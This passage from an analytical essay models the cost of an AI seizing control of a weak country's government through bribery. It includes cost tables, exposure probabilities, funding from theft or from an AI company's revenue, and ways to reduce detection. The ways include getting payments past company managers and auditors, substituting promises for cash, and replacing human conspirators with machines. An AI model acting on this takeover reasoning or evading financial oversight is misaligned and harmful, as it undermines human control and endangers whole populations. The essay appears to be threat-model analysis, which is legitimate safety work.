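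The risk of exposure also grows with every country added. Bribing 17 people in each of 193 countries would involve nearly 3,300 people. At 2.5 leaks per 10,000 people a year, the chance of exposure over two years would be 80 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent for a single country. A discovery in one country would warn the others. Success could also spread if officials elsewhere decided the AI was going to win, but the AI would first have to get that far undetected.

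### Three totals for one country

The estimates below are for a country with a weak government and, in the middle and high cases, an economy of $400 billion. The low case uses consumer prices and assumes the captured state pays the bribes after one year. The middle case scales the payments by national output and has the buyer pay for five years. The high case adds a guessed cost for a network and lowers the chance of success to 10 per cent, also a guess, because a private buyer has no embassy or army to support it.

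| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $12 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of success | 39 per cent | 39 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Cost per success | $31 million | $510 million | $10 billion |
| Keeping control, per year | $80 million | $320 million | $800 million |
| Years paid from outside | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | $110 million | $2.1 billion | $14 billion |

The high total is more than 100 times the low one, so the exercise gives a range of possibilities and no single best figure.

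The totals leave out exposure after the takeover. Suppose that the middle case depends on 17 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of talking in a year, and that exposure ends the control and the payments. The chance of keeping control for all five years is then 43 per cent, and each takeover that lasts that long costs about $4 billion. At the lower leak rates, the total hardly changes. The 39 per cent success rate already reflects plots that failed because somebody talked, so adding exposure before the takeover would count it twice.

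### Having money and being able to spend it

Thieves have already obtained money on this scale. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. That is about 57 times the low total, about three times the middle one and less than half the high one.

The thieves could not spend most of the $6.3 billion. Within days, companies and investigators had frozen about $3 billion. The thieves moved the rest so often that a former FBI official expected recovering more to be extremely difficult. The FBI could still track much of the movement, however, and published a list of the accounts involved. A researcher who tracks the group told Greig that it usually passes stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If launderers kept a third of the remaining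 $3.3 billion, the hackers would have $2.2 billion, barely enough for the middle case. On 23 November the US government began legal action to seize about $1.1 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

The hackers work for North Korea, which can shelter them and has nearly a decade of experience with such thefts. An AI that stole as much would have neither advantage at first. It would also have to hide its payments to officials, and the officials would have to spend the money without attracting attention, which Aldrich Ames failed to do when he bought a house and two Jaguars.

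Lawful income would be easier to spend. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The low total would be less than 1 per cent of that. But Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so the revenue was not spare cash. An AI working inside a leading AI company would have to get $110 million past the managers who approve spending and the auditors who check it afterwards. A company that let AI agents approve each other's payments would remove much of that obstacle.

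The two sources of money therefore have different weaknesses. Investigators look for stolen money from the day it disappears. A company's money attracts little suspicion, but people monitor it. In either case, each payment to an official is another thing somebody could reveal.

### Which assumption matters most

The low total, for people who think influence is cheap, depends mainly on how old prices are converted to today's money. Adjusting for consumer prices gives $110 million, less than twice what crypto committees spent on one Ohio Senate race in 2026. Scaling the same payments by national output gives about $830 million. An AI might get the smaller sum from a modest business or a few admirers, but the larger one would be much harder to collect unnoticed.

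Those who doubt the power of money would object that the 39 per cent of attempts that succeeded include some governments that would have fallen anyway. If a share *b* of the targeted governments would have fallen without American help, each additional success costs as much as one attempt divided by 0.39 − *b*. In the middle case, with attempts at $200 million, this is about $1.1 billion if *b* is 20 per cent and $5 billion if it is 35 per cent. If *b* is 39 per cent, the money achieved nothing and no budget would be large enough to buy an additional success. *b* can't be calculated from O'Rourke's list, but the American habit of backing officers who were already plotting suggests that it was well above zero.

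The total could be far too high if the AI can use something other than money, because it counts everything as paid in cash. Promises could replace some of that cash if people believed them. The general in the earlier example required a promise of $1 billion in place of $10 million in cash. If he thought the AI was 80 per cent likely to keep its word, instead of 20 per cent, a promise of $250 million would be enough.

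Replacing people with machines would matter even more, since it would also leave fewer people who could talk. If machines did the work of all but three of the 17 people, the chance of exposure over two years at the 1 per cent rate would fall from 29 per cent to 6 per cent. The main expense would then be getting control of the machines, and there is no price for that in any coup or bribery case on record.
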